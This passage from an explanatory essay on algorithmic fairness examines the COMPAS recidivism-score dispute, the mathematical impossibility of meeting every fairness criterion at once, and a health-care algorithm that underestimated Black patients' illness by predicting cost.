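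In its reply to the company's 37-page critique, ProPublica added a third argument, based on the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a medium or high score multiplies the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so such a score was more informative about a white defendant. ProPublica also claimed that a white defendant with a medium or high score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table contradicts this. Before scoring, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants (1,901 ÷ 1,795) and 0.65 for white defendants (966 ÷ 1,488). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratios gives 1.70 and 1.45, which correspond to the same 63 and 59 per cent as before.

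Three criminal justice researchers with no stake in COMPAS sided with Northpointe. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, complained that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests. Those standards ask whether a given score predicts the same result for each group. A difference in average scores is not enough to show bias. They applied this test to 5,278 of the Black and white defendants and got these rates of new arrest:

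| COMPAS category | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Race did not significantly improve predictions of new arrests once age, sex and the COMPAS score were taken into account. The score also ranked people about equally well among Black and white defendants. If one person with a new arrest and one without were picked at random, the person with the arrest had the higher score about 70 per cent of the time. Where arrest rates within a risk category differed by race, as in the low category, the score understated how often Black defendants would be arrested. The differences were larger for violent offences, where 47 per cent of high-scoring Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 38 per cent of high-scoring white defendants.

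Some of their other objections are weaker. They said that Northpointe designed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That criticism applies more to Broward County, which used the scales for such defendants, than to the reporters, who tested them as the county used them. They also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. But when they counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rates were 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, while the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to about three.

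Flores and colleagues feared that the article would turn policymakers against scores that might be less biased than judges and officials deciding alone. That is possible, but neither they nor ProPublica compared COMPAS with the decisions Broward's judges would have made without it. Both also relied on arrests, which are only a stand-in for offending.

### An error in the two-year data

ProPublica released its data and code with the article. O'Neil praised the release the next day in a post on mathbabe, *propublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016). The data became a standard test case for fairness research. Researchers still use them because few public data sets contain both individual scores and outcomes, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes.

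It took three years for someone to report a basic mistake in them. The arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two-year record. ProPublica dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. A man scored in October 2014, for example, stayed in the data only if he was arrested again. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people who should not have been there. Removing them lowered the overall two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, with these effects by race:

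| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding holds despite its mistake. The false positive rates could not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and all the extra people had one. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra people had about the same mix of scores as others with new arrests.

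With the correction, the gap in positive predictive value, Northpointe's measure, widens from 4 percentage points to 6, and about half of the white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest within two years. Barenstein points out that Northpointe had reanalysed the data without noticing the problem, as had Flores and colleagues.

### Did the formula treat race as age?

ProPublica's regression had a different weakness because it grouped defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), treating a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out how COMPAS used age. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to someone with no criminal record and no other risk factors. If the formula in Northpointe's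 guide were right, these lowest scores would fall on a straight line.

Each extra year of age lowered the general reoffending score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.033 until about 50 and by 0.021 after that. On this estimate, age alone would put the 26-year-old about 0.8 points above the 44-year-old. The Black defendants were also younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. In a regression that measures age so coarsely, part of the effect of age can easily appear as an effect of race.

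Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2 or 3 per cent. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. This casts serious doubt on the 45 per cent figure but does not show that the true figure is zero, because the researchers lacked the answers on jobs, education and drug use, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after age.

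They also argue that ProPublica's argument from error rates fails. They say that by adjusting for age and criminal history in the regression, the reporters accepted that a score based only on those facts would be fair. Yet a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, also has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. A simple model using age and earlier offences has gaps in error rates as large as those of COMPAS.

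These comparisons explain much of the gap, but they do not show that it is harmless. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended is still more likely than a white one to get a bad rating, whether because of his age or something else. ProPublica could have used the regression to look for a cause and the error rates to measure the burden without contradicting itself. The age rule shows that a racial gap in false positives is not, by itself, evidence of anything specific to COMPAS.

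### COMPAS against untrained people

A separate dispute arose in 2018 over whether COMPAS was worth using at all. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences as adults and juveniles, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. The researchers also built a formula with just two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, and found it about as accurate as COMPAS with its 137 questions.

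Eight researchers and officials, including Holsinger, Flores and Lowenkamp, replied sharply to the comparison with people in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They argued that the test had been made easy for the volunteers. The descriptions contained almost only good predictors, which a judge must pick out of a thick file. The volunteers also learned after every guess whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such feedback. COMPAS still outperformed the volunteers by a small but statistically significant margin. The reply's suggestion that a $5 bonus for accuracy might have led volunteers to consult old criminology textbooks is less convincing.

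Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the main objections with 645 new participants. They got nearly the same result under conditions close to the original ones. People were 64 per cent accurate and COMPAS 65 per cent. People who got no feedback were 62 per cent accurate, so learning from feedback was not the main reason people had done well on these cases.

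The result did not carry over to rarer outcomes. When the task was to predict violent offences, for which only 11 per cent of defendants had a new arrest, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. (Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also have scored 89 per cent, so the figure says more about people's mistakes than about COMPAS's skill.)

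People also made poor use of extra information. In one set of LSI-R cases, the researchers added ten facts, including work, education and drinking, and gave participants no feedback. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest included 58 per cent of the people who later returned to prison, hardly better than picking at random. The half with the highest LSI-R scores included 74 per cent. This is good evidence that a score can beat unaided judgment in conditions more like a court's, although the participants were members of the public, not judges.

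These findings still do not justify the long questionnaire. Lin and colleagues' own statistical model, using only the few facts in the short descriptions, classified 68 per cent of the Broward defendants correctly, 3 percentage points more than COMPAS.

### The case for short, published models

Rudin and colleagues think the argument over fairness has distracted people from secrecy, which is easier to fix. If a simple formula predicts as well as COMPAS, courts have little reason to use a secret one. Academics already build equally accurate models and give them away, which weakens the case for allowing secrecy to reward a company's research.

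Longer questionnaires also leave more room for mistakes. Even if clerks got only 1 per cent of entries wrong, a form with 137 answers would contain more than one error on average. The violent score uses at most 26 of those answers, but if mistakes occurred independently, about 23 per cent of defendants would still have at least one error among those 26. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward data with long criminal records and the lowest possible violent score, including one man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, among them armed robbery. They could not tell whether someone had entered the data wrongly or the formula had worked as intended, because they could not see the formula.

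Glenn Rodríguez faced the same obstacle. He was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not prove that it had changed his score. O'Neil had described this difficulty with the LSI-R.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reply to their critics in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and give an example of the alternative, a rule that a computer found by searching past cases. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences, for men aged 19 or 20, and for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences. They do not recommend using the rule, which has the obvious fault of predicting an arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 23-year-old with three offences. A defence lawyer could point this out in a sentence, which nobody can do with COMPAS.

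Northpointe answered that the formula in its guide was an informal description, and that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that the people being scored did not have this access. In the 2016 *Loomis* case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had required a written list of COMPAS's limitations, including the secrecy of its calculation, but had not required the company to reveal the calculation. Rudin and colleagues did not want courts to return to relying on judges alone, because judges' reasoning is also hidden and may be more biased. They noted that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

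## Why a score cannot pass every test of fairness

ProPublica and Northpointe drew opposite conclusions from the same Broward County records because their tests of fairness conflict. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved that no redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied both tests unless its predictions were nearly perfect. The proofs use only school algebra, but it is harder to decide which test a court should give up and whether doing so wrongs anyone.

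### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from the definitions of the error rates. Imagine that a court scores N people, and that a share p of them, the base rate, go on to have a new arrest. If the score's false negative rate is FNR, the number of these people it correctly marked high risk is:

true positives = p × N × (1 − FNR)

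If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.60, there are 40 wrong marks for every 60 right ones. In general:

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Dividing by the number of people with no new arrest, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate (FPR). The N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must be higher too, unless the score's high-risk marks are never wrong.

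Suppose the PPV is 0.60 and the FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 600 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 240 |
| Of these, marked high risk | 195 | 156 |
| People with no new arrest | 300 | 360 |
| Of these, marked high risk | 130 | 104 |
| Positive predictive value | 195 ÷ 325 = 60% | 156 ÷ 260 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 130 ÷ 300 = 43% | 104 ÷ 360 = 29% |

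The first group has more false positives and fewer people without a new arrest, and both differences push its rate up.

A builder who wants equal false positive rates has to let either the false negative rates or the PPV differ between the groups. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29 per cent while keeping its PPV at 60 per cent would raise its false negative rate from 35 to 57 per cent. If the builder equalised both error rates instead, a high-risk mark would be correct 69 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same mark differently depending on the defendant's group.

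In ProPublica's data from Broward County, the base rates were 51 and 39 per cent. Chouldechova calculated that the first option would have required COMPAS to miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28 per cent. She thinks letting the PPV differ may be the better choice in at least some cases.

### The same conflict without a threshold

Northpointe could have objected that COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10, and that the false positives appear only when someone draws a line between low and high. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem that does not depend on any such line. They treat a score as a probability and set three conditions:

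1. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This is a strict form of calibration.
2. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

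The proof starts by adding up the scores. Ten people with a score of 0.3 contribute 3 points to the total and, if the score is calibrated, three outcomes. The same holds at every score, so a group's average score must equal its base rate p. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y is the average score of people with it, then:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to:

x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

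The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, x must equal 1 − y in the first group and two-thirds of 1 − y in the second. Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone who will have the outcome gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. If y were 0.6 in both groups, people without the outcome would average 0.40 in the first group and 0.27 in the second.

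When base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, so the conflict disappears. The builder could then always meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score would be useless because it would not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS is far from perfect, since it ranks a random pair of defendants correctly about 70 per cent of the time. The theorem applies equally to probabilities that a judge estimates without a formula, so the problem would remain if scores were abolished, and it would be harder to see because judges rarely write their estimates down.

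### One threshold, different error rates

Some researchers think courts should stop trying to equalise error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare the cost of detaining a defendant with the expected benefit. Detention has a cost, c, whether or not the defendant would have offended. If the defendant would have offended, detention also prevents a crime, a benefit worth b. For a defendant whose risk of offending is r, the expected benefit is r × b, so detention is worthwhile when r is greater than c ÷ b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50 per cent. The threshold is the same for everyone as long as the costs and benefits are the same.

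A single threshold can produce different error rates even when base rates are equal. In an invented example, a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent, and its estimates are exactly right:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People below the threshold | 50 at 20% risk | 80 at 35% risk |
| People above the threshold | 50 at 60% risk | 20 at 60% risk |
| Expected offenders | 10 + 30 = 40 | 28 + 12 = 40 |
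| Wrongly detained | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Wrongly released | 10 of 40 (25%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, whatever their group. The error rates differ because more of group C's members are above the threshold. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it is a poor guide to where the threshold is. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

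Equal error rates would therefore usually require a different threshold for each group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines rules that give each race the same false positive rate. It proves that, among these rules, the one that best balances crime prevented against people detained sets a separate threshold for each race. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. It would release some Black defendants while detaining white defendants who were no riskier. The researchers expect US courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule.

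Treating equally risky people alike can also require using a protected trait, such as sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. A court that ignored sex and applied one threshold to these scores would detain some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

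Calibration does not guarantee fair treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how an official could discriminate while keeping scores calibrated. Suppose that 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants reoffend, and that the court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30 per cent. The official uses arrest records to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but the court detains only Black defendants. Banks once did something similar when they judged loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances, a practice known as redlining.

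The researchers found no evidence that anyone had built a risk score this way on purpose, but a builder who carelessly leaves out useful inputs could get the same result. Even perfect calibration figures from Northpointe therefore could not have shown by themselves that COMPAS was unbiased, and an auditor would also need to see the inputs.

### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. He imagines the organisers of a caving trip who have to exclude anyone over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. The organisers exclude everyone with a stride above a certain length, and wrongly turn away 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted (a false positive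 rate of 20 per cent) and 40 of the 80 men (50 per cent). Yet a man and a woman with the same stride get the same treatment and face the same chance of a mistake. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude women whose strides they would accept in a man.

Long also imagines a government that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest, so that a false positive benefits the person who receives it. Equal false positive rates would still require a higher threshold for Black people, which would make it harder for them to get the money. He concludes that in a fair procedure, the choice of threshold gives proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to the procedure's mistakes. In his view, calibration is necessary for fairness once the threshold is right, and equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient.

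Another philosopher, Brian Hedden, uses coins to reach a similar conclusion. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a forecaster predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. No forecast could be fairer, since the forecaster ignores which room a person is in. But if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the false positive rates will usually differ, as they did in groups C and D.

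These examples show that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but not that this happened in Broward County, because police and courts help produce an arrest record and nobody produces a stride or a coin in that way. Long accepts this. He argues only that COMPAS's false positive rates are the wrong evidence against it, not that COMPAS is fair.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that error rates deserve attention. She says calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is usually about what the judge does. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it suggests how an institution weighs one kind of mistake against the other. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS wrongly rated 151 Black defendants medium or high risk for every 100 it wrongly rated low risk. For white defendants,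 the figure was 76. Hellman treats such an imbalance as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof of it.

That caution is necessary. In the example of groups C and D, the ratio is 20 to 10 in one group and 8 to 28 in the other, even though the court uses one threshold and estimates risk without error. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that anyone has applied a harsher standard to one group, though it is much better evidence of who is harmed by the mistakes.

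Chouldechova works out how large that payment can be. If a court gives everyone marked high risk a longer sentence and everyone else a shorter one, then, among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between two groups' average sentences is:

gap = (longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR of first group − FPR of second group)

If a high-risk score means 12 months in jail and a low-risk score means none, the false positive rates of 43 and 29 per cent from the first example produce a gap of about 1.7 months. Chouldechova also applied sentencing ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's to the Broward defendants. Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants, both among people who were later arrested and among those who were not, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. The sentences were hypothetical, and for lack of data she gave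 everyone the same prior record score. But the gap in false positive rates also appeared among defendants with few earlier offences, so long criminal records do not fully explain it.

Long is right that a gap in false positive rates does not by itself show that a score treats anyone unfairly. But people wrongly classed as high risk still go to jail. By Chouldechova's formula, the gap in punishment between groups shrinks as the penalties for high and low scores become more alike, so bringing those penalties closer could help without separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who oppose equalising error rates, also suggest replacing jail with supervision in the community, collecting better data and raising the threshold for everyone.

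### What equal rates would cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County to estimate how much requiring equal rates would increase violent crime. They replaced the COMPAS scores with their own model, fitted to the same data without race, which predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30 per cent of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, choosing thresholds on 70 per cent of the defendants and testing them on the rest.

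With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. Removing these gaps had the following estimated costs:

| What the court equalises | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
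|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the court would have released the person under the single threshold. Because the number of places in jail is fixed, each low-risk person the court jails takes the place of someone riskier, whom it releases.

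The increases are relative, so if people released under the single threshold would have committed 100 violent crimes, a rule with equal false positive rates would lead to about 107. The comparison is also with the safest rule the researchers could find, not with what Broward's judges were doing. A rule with equal false positive rates could therefore lead to 7 per cent more violent crime than the safest rule and still be safer than the judges' decisions. The researchers also seem to have repeated the error that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's data, since they kept people with a violent arrest even if two years had not yet passed. This would overstate how common violence was, though its effect on the differences between the rules is hard to guess.

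### Calibrated to a biased record

All these results concern the recorded outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their theorem takes the labels as given, wherever they came from. If the label is arrest, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still be wrong about how likely people are to offend.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 per cent, so the theorem applies even though the true base rates are equal. Suppose also that a calibrated score gives some people in each group a 30 per cent chance of arrest. If police catch the same share of offenders among these people as in their group overall, 40 per cent of them reoffend in the heavily policed group and 60 per cent in the other. A court that wants to predict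 reoffending rather than arrest therefore cannot interpret the score the same way for both groups.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai use this possibility to dispute the 2017 estimates. They argue that if arrests exaggerate offending by Black people, a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. Equalising the rates might even correct the error in the record. They also cite research showing that builders can usually find several equally accurate models that affect groups differently, so some disparities may be removable without losing accuracy. That is a good reason to search for such models, but Chouldechova's identity limits what the search can achieve when recorded base rates differ.

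For their own test, they used standard software that adjusts a model until it meets a chosen fairness condition as closely as possible. On a set of 60,789 COMPAS scores, requiring equal shares of low-risk ratings lowered accuracy from 76 to 53 per cent for Black people and from 82 to 78 per cent for everyone else. Those data do not record who reoffended, so the researchers turned to ProPublica's two-year file of new arrests, with Barenstein's correction, which left 6,216 people. Their published counts cover 1,244 of them. The usual model differs between the two tests because the researchers ran a separate search for each condition:

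| | Black, no new arrest, marked high risk | Black, new arrest, marked low risk | Others, no new arrest, marked high risk | Others, new arrest, marked low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model, first test | 63 of 359 | 107 of 262 | 27 of 444 | 124 of 179 |
| Adjusted for equal shares marked low risk | 2 of 359 | 250 of 262 | 1 of 444 | 171 of 179 |
| Usual model, second test | 96 of 359 | 62 of 262 | 45 of 444 | 89 of 179 |
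| Adjusted for equal error rates | 27 of 359 | 133 of 262 | 12 of 444 | 128 of 179 |

The first adjustment made the groups equal by marking 1,221 of the 1,244 people low risk, which is close to having no score. It missed 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest. Uneven policing may well explain some of those arrests, but it is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

The second adjustment supports their case better. Total mistakes rose only from 292 to 300, with 102 fewer people wrongly marked high risk and 110 more wrongly marked low risk. The false positive rate fell from 27 to 8 per cent for Black people and from 10 to 3 per cent for everyone else, so the gap narrowed considerably but did not close. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many missed arrests a court would accept to avoid one needless detention.

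The adjusted model also marked only 219 people high risk, compared with 431 before. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed, so the two papers' estimates apply to different policies. A county that detains fewer people can avoid detaining many who would not have reoffended, but it could do much the same by raising a single threshold for everyone. The 2017 estimates also used a different label, arrests for violence, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider less vulnerable to biased policing than the arrests of all kinds that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai counted.

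Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that lower accuracy in predicting arrests need not mean more crime. They also make a stronger claim, that equalising the rates does not reduce public safety. This holds only if the adjustment is no larger than the bias in the arrests, and they concede that it could be larger. To check this, a court would need an estimate of how unevenly police catch offenders of different races, and neither paper measures offending directly.

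## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals can check medical spending against illness because their records show both, whereas courts cannot check arrests against actual offending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such hospital records to test a commercial score that health systems across the United States relied on to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

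### How the score controlled entry to the programme

"High-risk care management" programmes are for patients with complex needs, such as someone with diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. They provide specially trained nurses and extra primary-care appointments, in the hope of treating problems before they become emergencies. These services are expensive, so health systems use scores to decide who should get them. By industry estimates in 2019, all tools of this kind together covered roughly 200 million people a year in the US. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) puts the number at over 70 million for the algorithm in the study.

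The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary-care doctor information from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit. A high score was good for the patient, unlike a high score in court, so the harmful mistake was to score a sick person too low. Even a very high score did not guarantee a place. Of the yearly records, 3 per cent were above the upper threshold, but only 1.3 per cent ended in enrolment.

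The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in one year from the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but the manufacturer left out race.

Cost was a convenient label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it sums up a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. Predicting cost was also common practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

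### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers used the scores and later records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 to compare people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier medical research links differences of this size to death rates 7.6 and 30 per cent higher, respectively. The researchers ran several checks that ruled out any large distortion from the programme itself improving high scorers' health.

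Yet Black and white patients with the same score later had nearly the same average costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost and would have passed the test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 against $7,540).

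Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000 a year, so a model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score. It could rank the Black patient, who is sicker, higher only by getting the cost wrong. Better data or a more powerful model would not have helped, because the manufacturer would have used them to predict cost more accurately.

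The study does not establish why spending differed. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic because of transport, work or childcare, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. They cite an Oakland trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. In the study's data, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their illnesses had gone untreated for longer.

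Anyone who looked only at Black patients' share of the records above the automatic threshold would have missed all this. That share was 17.7 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent of all the yearly records, so the score might have seemed to favour them.

### Two estimates of what a better score would change

The researchers write in their abstract that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation, not from retraining the model on a different label, which had a much smaller effect.

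For the simulation, the researchers compared a white patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill, and by then 46.5 per cent of the people above it were Black. No hospital could choose patients this way, because the method uses illnesses recorded during the year that the score is supposed to forecast. The researchers also never replaced a healthier Black patient with a sicker white one. The simulation measures how much illness the score missed, and 46.5 per cent is probably higher than any usable score would reach.

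The retraining experiment used only information that a hospital would have in advance. The researchers built three models on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that needed care that year. For each model, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

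| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost raised the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The starting figure is lower than the commercial score's 17.7 per cent because it comes from the researchers' own cost model.

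The patients chosen by the illness model also had about 40 per cent more chronic conditions than those chosen by the cost model. They accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but almost the same share of the avoidable costs that better care might reduce (18.2 per cent against 18.7). The hospital could choose both sicker patients and more Black patients by switching models, without setting a separate threshold for each race. In the Broward County estimates, by contrast, narrowing the racial gap in error rates made predictions of violent arrests less useful.

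### How well the remedy holds up

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the medical records, so they released synthetic ones, which a program generates to imitate the patterns in the originals. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these to examine the error in more detail. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35 against an actual average of 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the records, and too high for everyone healthier.

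Part of the racial gap arose because the score underestimated how ill the sickest patients of both races were, and 49 per cent of the Black patients' records were in that group, compared with 33 per cent of the white patients'. Even within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' illnesses by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. Modenesi and colleagues then trained one model on cost and another on illness. Training on illness instead of cost cut the overall racial gap from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. Their cost model also overestimated women's illnesses by 0.73 conditions more than men's, which an audit of race alone would not have found.

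A builder who has only cost data can still reduce the problem by removing inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose rule for dropping inputs was discussed earlier, tried this on the same synthetic records. They kept cost as the label but removed race, sex, age and past spending, leaving 128 of the 150 inputs, nearly all about current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, at every programme size they considered. Past spending had helped the larger model predict future spending, but it had also allowed the model to distinguish between equally sick people whom the health system had treated differently.

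These two papers use synthetic data modeled on one hospital's data, so they don't show that the bias was widespread. *Understanding racial bias in health* and the manufacturer provide better evidence that it was. The paper found the bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey, and the manufacturer found it in its own national data.

Illness is also an imperfect label. A hospital usually knows that a patient has diabetes only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and people who see doctors less often are more likely to have undiagnosed disease. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues tested this in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) with a model that predicted doctors' diagnoses of diabetes from age, race and body mass index. It underestimated the true risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The chronic conditions in the Obermeyer study also came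 from diagnosis codes, and Black patients there had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. The true gap in illness may therefore have been larger than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses could reproduce some of the same bias.

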